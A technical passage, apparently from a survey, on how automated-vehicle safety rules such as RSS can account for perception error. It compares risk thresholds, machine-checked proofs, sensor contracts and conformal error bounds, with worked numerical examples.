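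Researchers have also tried to build probabilistic models of perception errors that can replace the camera and network in a proof. Such a model must be conservative, meaning that it never makes perception look better than it is. According to *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), it is still an open question how to build a provably conservative model for a camera and a large detection network. Even with plenty of validation data, the estimated error rates are uncertain, and the models use separate states to represent quantities that vary continuously in a real sensor.

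## Risk-based envelopes: allowing a stated chance that the distance is too short

In PURSS, the developer chooses the probability that the set of credible states contains the true one. Bernhard and colleagues instead apply the probability to the safe distance, accepting a stated chance that it is too short. They wanted a single figure for the whole car, because separate safety requirements for perception and planning leave it unclear how safe the two are together.

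Their method works with safety envelopes. A safety envelope limits where the planner may take the car, and for one car following another under RSS it amounts to keeping the safe distance. Let d_true be the distance that RSS would require if the software had perfect information, and d the distance that the car applies. The developer picks a risk threshold r, and the car must choose d so that

P(d_true > d) ≤ r

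The ordinary RSS proof applies whenever d is at least d_true, under its usual assumptions about braking and other drivers. The threshold therefore limits how often perception error can make the proof inapplicable, provided that the software's probabilities are right.

### How the gap grows as the threshold tightens

Suppose the software estimates the front car's speed in the worked example at 25 m/s, the gap and the ego vehicle's speed are known exactly, and the front car's true speed is normally distributed around the estimate. The normal distribution is assumed only for the arithmetic, and a real sensor's errors may be distributed quite differently. Only an overestimate of the front car's speed makes the gap too short, so r is the probability in one tail.

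| Risk threshold r | Gap if the standard deviation is 1 m/s | Gap if it is 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.0 m | 44.0 m |
| 10% | 47.9 m | 51.6 m |
| 1% | 51.0 m | 57.2 m |
| 0.1% | 53.1 m | 61.0 m |
| 10⁻⁶ | 57.5 m | 68.1 m |
| 10⁻⁹ | 60.5 m | 72.5 m |

A car that makes no allowance for error in the estimate and keeps 44.0 metres has too short a gap half the time. With the smaller standard deviation, lowering the allowed chance of too short a gap from 10 to 1 percent adds about 3 metres, as does lowering it from one in a million to one in a billion.

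As in the PURSS example, extra safety seems to require so little added distance only because the errors are assumed to be normally distributed. Suppose the software also mistakes a stopped car for one moving at 25 m/s once in a thousand estimates. Any threshold below 0.1 percent then requires the full 83.1 metres. At a threshold of 1 percent, the gap rises only from 51.0 to 51.1 metres, because the threshold limits how often the gap is too short but not by how much.

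Other measures of risk account for the size of the shortfall. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes giving each driving rule its own risk measure and threshold. A planned path satisfies a rule if its measured risk of violation stays within the threshold. The options include the worst case, the average, and conditional value at risk, which averages over a chosen share of the worst cases. In the example, the average required distance over the worst 1 percent of cases is 51.9 metres with normal errors alone and 55.1 metres once the stopped car is included. The gross error raises this measure, but 55.1 metres is still far too short for a stopped car.

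### The calculation and the merging test

With one uncertain speed, the envelope can be calculated directly from the normal distribution. Envelopes usually depend on several uncertain quantities, and Bernhard and colleagues find the right one with an iterative worst-case analysis. In the example, such a procedure could start at 25 m/s, lower the assumed speed in small steps, recalculate the RSS distance each time, and stop when the chance of an even lower speed falls to r.

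They extended the BARK simulator to include perception errors and compared the method with several other safety architectures in a simulated motorway merge. By changing the risk level, they could adjust the balance between safety and performance while accounting for perception uncertainty. This is evidence that the risk threshold works as a control, but it is weaker evidence about safety on the road, where the planner is not given the true distribution of perception errors.

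Merging is a good test because the car needs room both in front and behind. With exact measurements, the earlier merging example needed 93 metres between the other two cars. If the estimates of those cars' speeds each have a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the space needed rises to 105 metres when each gap may have a 10 percent chance of being too short, 114 metres at 1 percent, and 136 metres at one in a million.

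### Compared with covering every credible state

For a single uncertain speed, a one-sided range with 99 percent confidence and a 1 percent threshold can give the same distance, here 51.0 metres. The two methods differ when several quantities are uncertain. Suppose the measured gap also has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A developer who gives each quantity its own range, and splits the 1 percent equally between them, needs a measured gap of 53.0 metres. With a threshold on the combined result, the developer needs only about 51.1 metres, because both errors are unlikely to be large and in the unsafe direction at once.

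To get this saving, the developer has to know the joint distribution of the errors, which is much harder to establish than a range. When firm limits are available, the developer also gives up a guarantee. With the earlier limit of 2 m/s on the speed error, a gap of 50.0 metres is always enough, whereas a 1 percent threshold allows some gaps to be too short even if every assumption behind it is true. PURSS also covers questions that aren't about quantities, such as whether a traffic light is red.

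### Koopman's refusal and a possible reply

Koopman and colleagues kept probability distributions out of the RSS equations to preserve the value of the proof. By their standard, a gap of 51.0 metres is only probably enough, and choosing it hides the risk that the gap is too short.

Bernhard and colleagues could reply that a problem isn't hidden if the developer has to state its probability. Bernhard's dissertation, *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), suggests another reply, that too short a gap usually doesn't lead to a crash. Bernhard points out that people often drive closer than the safe distance in dense traffic without colliding, and that an automated car that never does so may brake abruptly and get hit from behind.

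The dissertation builds on a planner from Bernhard and Knoll (2021), *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*. The planner limits the share of driving time, β, during which the car violates its safety envelope. The software is given the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles, so the uncertainty is about what their drivers will do. In simulated motorway entries, the other vehicles started 15 to 25 metres apart at 8 to 14 m/s. With the parameters of the worked example, a car merging at 11 m/s would need a gap of about 33 metres, so strict RSS would keep it waiting. Bernhard found that the observed share of violations matched the specified one on average, and that there were no collisions with β at 10 percent.

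Bernhard proposes turning this into a safety argument by multiplying β by the probability that a violation leads to a collision. For illustration, if one violation in a thousand leads to a collision, a β of 0.1 gives a collision probability of 10⁻⁴ per manoeuvre. The multiplication is flawed because β is a share of time, not the probability that a manoeuvre contains a violation. A car could violate its envelope for a tenth of every manoeuvre and still comply, and the collision probability would then be 10⁻³ per manoeuvre.

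A collision rate measured from deliberate violations could be too low for violations caused by perception error. A driver who deliberately follows too closely knows the gap is short and can watch for brake lights, but a car that has overestimated the speed of the vehicle in front wrongly calculates that its gap is safe.

In the dissertation, Bernhard intends the argument for slow, dense traffic, below 50 km/h, where crashes are less severe, and leaves fast traffic to strict methods such as RSS. This narrows the disagreement with Koopman and colleagues. At motorway speeds, Koopman's objection seems the stronger argument, because a single large error can be fatal.

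### Adding up the risk over an hour

A threshold of 1 percent is less strict than it sounds. If the car always drives at the shortest distance allowed, the gap will be too short for an average of 36 seconds per hour. How those seconds are distributed depends on how long errors last.

| How long each error lasts | Average number of shortfalls per hour | Chance of at least one in an hour |
|---|---|---|
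| 0.1 s | 360 | Almost 100% |
| 10 s | 3.6 | 97% |
| 10 min | 0.06 | 6% |
| 1 hour | 0.01 | 1% |

The last row is probably the most dangerous, although it looks the safest. If an error lasts a tenth of a second, the next estimate corrects it before the car's response time is over. But a ten-second error outlasts an emergency stop, which takes less than six seconds at these speeds. Averaging several estimates helps only with short errors.

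A developer can limit the chance of any shortfall in an hour by dividing the allowed chance among that hour's estimates. Setting r to 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ for each estimate is enough to keep the hourly chance below 10⁻⁶. This holds however the errors depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The limit for each estimate is stricter than necessary when errors persist. With normal errors and a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the gap is 61.8 metres, but that number depends on the shape of the distribution more than six standard deviations from the centre, where no realistic test will produce any data.

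*Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors* (2021) counts risk only over the stretch of a junction where the car can no longer stop and is not yet safely across. The planner must keep the probability that any part of this stretch is unsafe below a chosen maximum. *Perceive with confidence* likewise applies its statistical bound on missed obstacles to a robot's whole run, so that a long-lasting miss can't pass as a series of acceptable moments.

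In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), who work at Intel and Mobileye, estimate collisions per hour from perception errors. They multiply the rate of safety-critical misses and ghosts by the probability of being in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. Their goal is 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours between collisions, which is 10 to 100 times their figure for the time between severe accidents among human drivers. Using recordings of traffic on German motorways, they conclude that reaching 10⁶ hours requires an error rate below 10⁻⁵. If that rate is per hour, as their formula requires, about one such error in ten would cause a collision.

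The multiplication is valid only if errors and dangerous situations are independent. Their independence is doubtful because heavy spray can both hide a car and make its driver brake. If half of the errors occurred in dangerous situations instead of a tenth, there would be five times as many collisions.

This model also accounts for duration. A false alarm that makes the car brake hard for one second at 130 km/h can cause a serious collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away. Oboril and colleagues therefore concentrate on missed dangers, and among these they treat errors in speed and distance as negligible compared with undetected objects. If they are right, risk-based envelopes address the smaller part of the problem on motorways, because they apply only to detected objects.

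### Other layers that act on risk

Several groups have added risk estimates to RSS without setting a threshold on the distance. *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users* (Gassmann, Dey and colleagues at Intel Labs, 2022) describes a safety layer that runs on a second channel beside the main driving software. On that channel, RSS monitors the planner's decisions. The wider project aims to assess and reduce the remaining risk while the car is driving. Tian and Shi (2025) divide an RSS-based envelope by direction, estimate the risk in each direction from the motion and position of nearby objects, and adjust the car's commands accordingly. They evaluated the system on Bench2Drive, a benchmark for automated driving.

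*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds an extension of RSS to the reward of an agent that learns to drive by trial and error, and tests this approach at junctions without traffic lights. The reward penalises risk before any collision happens, which improves on penalising crashes alone. But a reward limits risk less strictly than a threshold does, because the agent may accept more risk in exchange for enough progress.

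Position errors matter most near pedestrians. *Dependable Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles Considering Perception Uncertainties*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, estimates the uncertainty in a pedestrian's position and uses it in choosing the car's actions. The method improved safety in simulations where pedestrians behaved unexpectedly and in tests on recorded data with changing weather. The car's own position is also uncertain. In *Belief-Space Residual Risk for Automated Driving under Localization Uncertainty*, Karunainayagam, Gehrke and Diermeyer (2026) observe that existing measures of residual risk typically treat the car's position as known.

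Outright perception failures need a different calculation, since there may be no sensible probability distribution around what the software reported. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a monitor detects that perception has failed. The method then builds another plausible version of the scene and compares the planned path's risk in both. On the NuPlan driving dataset, it doubled the best competitor's F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are justified with the share of real dangers that trigger a warning. The method can assess only failures that the monitor detects.

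## Machine-checked proofs that include a bound on perception error

PURSS and risk-based envelopes add a margin for perception error to RSS rules proved by hand. Computers can check such proofs, and several research groups have included a bound on perception error in the model being checked. The theorem then covers a machine with imperfect sensors, as long as the errors stay within the bound. So far, they have done this mainly for tasks simpler than driving under the full RSS rules.

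### A checked proof of the RSS following distance

In 2022, Hasuo recommended checking the RSS proofs with a theorem prover that a person can guide, such as KeYmaera X, because earlier researchers had found no suitable fully automatic tool. Strauss and Mitsch did this in 2023 for two cars in a single lane.

Their model is a loop. In each round, the controller compares the gap with the RSS safe distance. If the gap is long enough, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits. If it is too short, the rear car must brake at a_min,brake or more. Both cars then move according to the ordinary equations of motion until the next comparison. The RSS response time ρ serves here as the longest interval between comparisons.

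To prove that no number of rounds leads to a collision, Strauss and Mitsch needed a loop invariant, which is a statement that holds at the start and that every round preserves. If x_r and x_f are the positions of the rear and front cars, the invariant is

x_r ≤ x_f and x_r + v_r² / (2 a_min,brake) ≤ x_f + v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

In words, the rear car is behind the front one and would still be behind it if both braked to a stop now. In the worked example, with both cars at 25 m/s, this requires a gap of 23.4 metres. The other 20.6 metres of the 44.0-metre safe distance are needed in case the rear car accelerates until the next check, half a second later.

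In theory, a computer could do the remaining arithmetic alone, but it would take far too long. Strauss and Mitsch therefore supplied intermediate steps for KeYmaera X to check.

They proved that the rule for following another car prevents collisions, and proved the same for two cars driving towards each other. Their rule for oncoming cars has both cars brake equally hard, so the worked example needs 166 metres instead of the 213 that RSS requires when the car in its own lane brakes more gently. They also proved that neither distance can be any shorter without a collision in the worst case. They left sideways movement to future work, because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping first and the proofs don't carry over easily.

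The proved model allows any controller that stays within the limits, but a real program has to pick one acceleration at a time. Strauss and Mitsch show how to prove that a specific program makes only choices the model allows, so the safety theorem also applies to it. They then compile the program to Python. A hand proof shows that the Python version behaves like the original. The proof assumes exact real arithmetic, but Python rounds numbers, so they suggest interval arithmetic as a remedy.

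The safe-distance formula printed in the paper has ½ a_accel where RSS has ½ a_accel ρ². This is presumably a misprint and not an error in what KeYmaera X checked, because the printed distance is too short for response times ρ above one second, and the theorem would be false. Engineers should therefore take the formula from the checked model rather than the paper.

The proof leaves out perception. The model has one variable for each car's position and one for its speed. The rear car's controller reads the same variables that the equations of motion update, so it always has the exact gap.

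### Rewriting a controller to tolerate errors

*Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi and colleagues, 2021) starts with a controller that is safe with perfect sensors and rewrites it to tolerate errors. The team included Salay and Czarnecki from the PURSS project.

The method uses Event-B, a language that models how events change a system's state. Each event has a guard, the condition under which it can happen, and an action, which changes the state. The method first gives the model two versions of the state, the true state s and the measured state ŝ. The user supplies a function ε(ŝ), which gives every true state that could have produced the measurement ŝ. The controller's guards use ŝ, but its actions change s, and the safety requirement applies to s.

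The example is a heater that must keep a swimming pool between 30 and 40°C. The original controller heats water below 30 degrees and cools water above 40. In between, it may change the temperature as long as the result stays in range. Suppose the thermometer can be wrong by up to 3 degrees and reads 29 when the water is 32. The controller may then heat the water by 11 degrees, expecting to reach 40, and the pool ends up at 43.

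The next step is to repair the controller. If the thermometer reads 29, the water is somewhere between 26 and 32 degrees. If the water is below 30, the controller must heat it by 4 to 10 degrees to be sure of ending in range. If the water is at 30 or above, the controller may heat it by up to 8 degrees. The rewritten controller does only what both cases allow, so it heats the water by 4 to 8 degrees. PURSS applies the same principle, but uses software to rewrite the controller automatically and check the result.

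Sometimes no single action suits every case. One version of the heater saves energy by changing the temperature by at most 4 degrees when the water is already in range. Suppose the thermometer reads 28 and can be wrong by 2 degrees. The water may be at 26 and need at least 4 degrees of heating, or at 30, where the controller may add at most 4. Adding exactly 4 degrees suits both cases, but if the thermometer could be wrong by more than 2 degrees, no single action would.

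The method's next repair drops the energy-saving restriction and allows any original action that keeps the water in range. This works for errors of up to 5 degrees, half the width of the permitted range. If this repair also fails, the engineers need a better sensor or a weaker safety requirement.

A car following another under RSS is an easier case than the pool because RSS lets it brake in every possible state, however large the perception error. The repair should therefore always succeed. A larger error bound only makes the car keep a longer gap.

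The proof covers every error that ε allows but provides no evidence that real perception errors stay within ε. According to the National Institute of Informatics' press release about the method, *Transformation of controller software for ensuring safe behavior under perceptual uncertainty* (2021), the size of the error is hard to estimate and depends on conditions such as fog. The heater work contains no sensor data.

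Kobayashi later applied Event-B to driving in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024), which models goal-aware RSS, an extension whose rules also guarantee that the car reaches its goal. In the paper's scenario, the car has to cross a lane of traffic and stop at a marked spot on the hard shoulder. If it only kept its distance from the vehicle ahead, it might stay trapped in its lane.

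Goal-aware RSS splits the manoeuvre into four stages: getting ready to merge, changing into the middle lane, moving onto the shoulder and stopping. Engineers work backwards from the last stage to find what must be true at the start of each stage for the next to succeed. To begin the last stage, for example, the car needs at least v² / (2 a_min,brake) of distance left, which is 62.5 metres at 25 m/s with braking of 5 m/s².

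The model switches between a planner and a simple, proved controller, as Hasuo proposed. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa worked out exactly when to switch by attempting the proof. The simple controller must take over if two more control cycles of full acceleration could break the condition. With 0.1-second cycles and acceleration of 3 m/s², the switch comes 70.6 metres before the marked spot.

This model is about RSS itself, but like the KeYmaera X proof it gives the controller the true positions and speeds. It also assumes that the other cars hold a constant speed, whereas ordinary RSS allows for hard braking. Since this model and the 2021 one both use Event-B, adding a measurement error by the 2021 method seems a natural next step. It would be harder than for following another car, because a car aiming for a marked spot can stop too early as well as too late.

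### Contracts for an emergency-braking system

A controller that tolerates a 2-metre error is useful only if the errors stay below 2 metres. Fränzle and Hein (2024) note in *Safer Than Perception* that safety targets for critical manoeuvres are considerably higher than the reliability figures for perception. Test results alone may therefore be too weak to support such a bound.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines test results with proofs and with guarantees from sensor manufacturers. The tool divides a system into components and gives each one a contract stating what it guarantees and under what conditions. The main example is an automatic emergency brake that must keep a car more than 5 metres behind the one ahead. The example doesn't use the RSS rules, but its task is similar and, like RSS, it assumes a limit on how hard the car ahead can brake. Neither car goes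 faster than 5.4 m/s (about 19 km/h).

Three sensors estimate the distance to the car ahead. The radar's contract guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if that car is at least 1.8 metres wide. The laser's contract guarantees the same accuracy when there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with machine-learning software, has no guarantee.

The software uses the median of the three readings. The median never lies outside the range between the radar and laser readings, so if both are within 0.1 metres of the truth, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. When both contracts apply, this bound doesn't depend on the sensors failing independently, unlike the argument for Mobileye's majority vote.

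A safety filter then checks the throttle command. If the measured distance is no more than a danger threshold plus 0.1 metres, the filter replaces the command with full braking. The extra 0.1 metres covers the largest error the contracts allow.

The complete argument rests on three kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The radar is accurate to 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumed, as a manufacturer's guarantee |
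| The laser is accurate to 0.1 m without rain or snow | Assumed, as a manufacturer's guarantee |
| The speedometer is exact | Assumed |
| The filter outputs the median of the three readings | Proved in Lean 4 |
| The distance estimate is accurate to 0.1 m in all other conditions | Tested in simulation |
| The safety filter brakes fully when the measured distance is too short | Proved in Lean 4 |
| Full braking slows the car by a set amount at each time step | Assumed to hold with at least 99% probability |
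| Accurate distances, full braking and the resulting slowdown keep the car more than 5 m away | Proved in Lean 4 |

Lean 4 is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof written by a person or by other software. The last proof in the table was difficult because it involves products of variables and rounding up and down, and no algorithm can prove or disprove every statement of that kind.

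In 35 percent of the simulated conditions, the car ahead is wide enough and the weather good enough for both sensor guarantees to apply, so the proof covers these cases without testing. Vin and colleagues spent eight hours simulating the other 65 percent. In 197 of 3,643 valid runs, the distance estimate was wrong by more than 0.1 metres at some point. From these results, the tool calculated with 99.9 percent confidence that the estimate stays accurate in at least 93.3 percent of such runs. Including the cases covered by proof raises this lower bound to 95.59 percent of all runs.

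The assumption about braking allows another 1 percent of runs to fail, which leaves 94.59 percent, with an overall confidence of 99.8 percent. Subtracting the full 1 percent is valid even if perception and braking tend to fail together. When Vin and colleagues spent the same eight hours testing perception in all conditions, without using the sensor guarantees, they could show only 91.55 percent.

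A guarantee of 94.59 percent still allows about one run in 18 to fail, which would be unacceptable for a real emergency brake. But a run counts as a failure whenever the estimate is wrong by more than 0.1 metres, even if the car never gets too close, so the rate of dangerous approaches may be much lower. Even unlimited test runs would raise the figure only to around 95.4 percent, because the perception system exceeds its tolerance in several percent of runs. To raise it further, engineers would have to improve the sensors or prove that the car stays safe with larger errors.

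A more serious limitation is that the test used no real perception software. Each simulated sensor starts with the true distance and adds an error. The radar sometimes overestimates the distance, more often for narrow cars, the laser sometimes underestimates it in rain or snow, and the camera adds a small random error. The test therefore measures how often these simulated errors exceed the tolerance, not how often a camera network's errors do on a real street. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

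In the second example, a drone flies along a wall in wind. None of the 1,738 simulated flights outside the sensors' rated conditions failed, which gave a guarantee of 99.81 percent at 99.9 percent confidence. Here, more flights without a failure would raise the 99.81 percent figure.

Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the emergency brake by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code wrote proofs of similar complexity in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks the proofs, so their correctness doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote them. If proofs become this quick to produce, gathering evidence about perception will take most of the effort in a safety argument.

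### An error bound from recorded runs

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) calculates an error bound from test data. Geng, Waite and colleagues record many runs of a system, along with the true state at each moment, and apply conformal prediction, which sets ranges from past errors and was mentioned earlier in connection with PURSS.

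Errors often depend on the system's state. A camera image may blur at high speed, for example, and lidar pulses may reflect badly at certain angles. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into regions and calculate a separate bound for each. In each region, they take the largest error from each recorded run and sort these from smallest to largest. With N runs and a permitted failure probability of α for the region, the bound is the value at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

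Suppose engineers record 999 runs, all of which pass through five regions, and allow each region a 1 percent chance of failure. The bound for each region is the 990th smallest of its 999 values. A new run has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding the bound in a given region, and at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding at least one of the five bounds.

Taking the largest error from each run avoids the problem that errors in successive video frames are related, because each run counts as one example. It also needs less data than setting a separate bound for each time step. If a run has 200 steps, a 5 percent overall chance of failure allows only 0.025 percent per step, and engineers would need at least 3,999 runs to get any finite bound.

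A program then calculates every state the system could reach if its errors stay within the bounds. It starts from all the permitted starting states, works out where the system could be one step later, and repeats this until the end of the run. If none of these states is unsafe, the system is safe for the whole run with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is now the total for all regions. The developer chooses this total. Looser error bounds make the calculated set of states grow faster, so Geng and colleagues use a search algorithm to find regions and failure probabilities that keep the bounds tight.

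A hand proof shows that the statistical bound, which comes from measurements, can be combined with the calculation. The main assumption is that future runs use the same controller, have the same length and come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must climb a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In both cases, the calculated sets of states were significantly smaller than with an earlier method whose bounds vary with time instead of state. Neither task uses RSS, but a bound of this kind could be used in the RSS formula. Suppose tests showed that the estimated speed of the car ahead is accurate to 1 m/s at distances up to 60 metres and to 2 m/s beyond that. With both cars at 25 m/s, the safe distance would be 47.1 metres, compared with 50.0 metres if the 2 m/s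 bound applied everywhere.

Such bounds are hard to use on the road because each region is defined by the true state, which is available to engineers when they analyse recordings but not to the car while it is driving.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, address this difficulty with perception contracts. For each true state x, the contract M(x) lists the outputs that the perception software may produce. The actual output must always be on the list, and the controller must keep the car safe whichever listed output it receives. Other researchers had already used such contracts to verify lane keeping and automated drone landings in advance.

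While driving, the car knows the output y but not the state x. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}

The controller checks all the true states that could have produced the perception output. If none of them threatens safety, it uses the output as it is. Otherwise, it acts as though the riskiest of them were the true state.

Suppose a camera reports a gap of 50 metres in fog, and the contract allows this report for true gaps between 40 and 55 metres. The safe distance in the worked example is 44.0 metres, so a gap of 50 metres would require no action. But the true gap could be as short as 40 metres, so the car brakes.

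Miao and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a camera-based adaptive cruise control system that keeps its distance from the car ahead and stays in its lane but doesn't follow RSS. Its perception software used two existing neural networks, YOLO to detect vehicles and LaneNet to detect lanes. The original system became unsafe in 45 scenarios with various roads and weather, and the correction kept it safe in 33 of them (73 percent). The corrected runs took only 2.8 percent longer on average, so the car did not stay safe simply by stopping.

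The theory guarantees that the true state is in the set if the perception software obeys the contract. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, Miao and colleagues estimate the set from data instead of deriving it from a verified contract. They do this by training a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers rather than a single one. The network can leave out the true state, and they suggest this is why the 12 scenarios stayed unsafe.

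Choosing a single riskiest state works well for following another vehicle, where a shorter gap is always worse. It is less suitable when reducing one risk increases another. For example, if a car may be too close to either edge of its lane, steering away from one edge takes it towards the other. PURSS handles this better because it checks each action against every possible state, though it may allow no steering at all.

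### Missed objects

A bound of 0.1 metres or 3 degrees limits the error in a measurement, but when the software misses a car, there is no measurement to bound. Each of these methods could treat a miss as some kind of error, with different results.

In the Event-B method, engineers could include states with an undetected car in ε, so that an apparently empty road might contain a stationary vehicle. Perception contracts also allow this. Miao and colleagues give an example in which the detector misses a vehicle in bad weather, so the states consistent with "no vehicle" should include one where a vehicle is present. But a car that always acted on the riskiest possibility would then have to brake on every empty road in such weather. To make the car usable, engineers would have to exclude misses they consider rare enough, and they would need to measure how rare those misses are.

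ScenicProver's radar contract rules out misses by assumption, because guaranteeing that the distance is accurate to 0.1 metres also guarantees that the radar detects every car at least 1.8 metres wide. A radar with a filter like the one in Ford's cruise control, which ignored stationary vehicles at high speed, could break the contract in good weather, whatever the width of the car ahead. A manufacturer would have to add conditions about speed and movement before making this guarantee.

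With conformal prediction, engineers could record a miss as an infinite error. If a detector misses the car ahead in one run out of 100 and the permitted failure probability is 5 percent, the calculated bound can still be a few metres, because the misses fall within the 5 percent of runs that the bound doesn't cover. The guarantee would be correct, but engineers couldn't tell from the size of the bound that the remaining failures include driving into a car at full speed.

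### Conditions that differ from the tests

A guarantee based on test data can fail when conditions change, even if the perception software stays the same. Suppose the recorded runs all took place in clear weather and support a bound on perception error that holds in 95 percent of runs. If a tenth of later runs are in fog and the bound fails in all of those, it holds in only about 85.5 percent of later runs. Engineers can't calculate this figure without the share of foggy runs, which they may not know in advance.

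ScenicProver's figure of 94.59 percent assumes that the sensor guarantees cover 35 percent of driving. If every journey involved rain, snow or a narrow car ahead, in the same proportions as in the tests, the guarantees would cover none of it and the same results would support only 92.3 percent. An engineer can recalculate the figure for a rainier city, but not for a condition missing from the simulation, such as mud on the laser.

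Miao and colleagues rely on experts to choose the most important environmental factors, such as weather and lighting. In a condition the experts left out, the Bayesian network would have to detect that the image is unfamiliar and widen its set of possible states. Dietterich's objection on LessWrong could be raised against relying on the network to do this.

Changes to the car's own software can also require new tests or proofs. Vin and colleagues designed ScenicProver so that engineers need to retest or reprove only the components that have changed. After retraining the camera network, engineers would have to repeat the perception tests but could keep the proof of the safety filter. Under the method of Geng and colleagues, even a new controller requires new recordings with the same camera, because the car may now drive through states in which its perception works less well.
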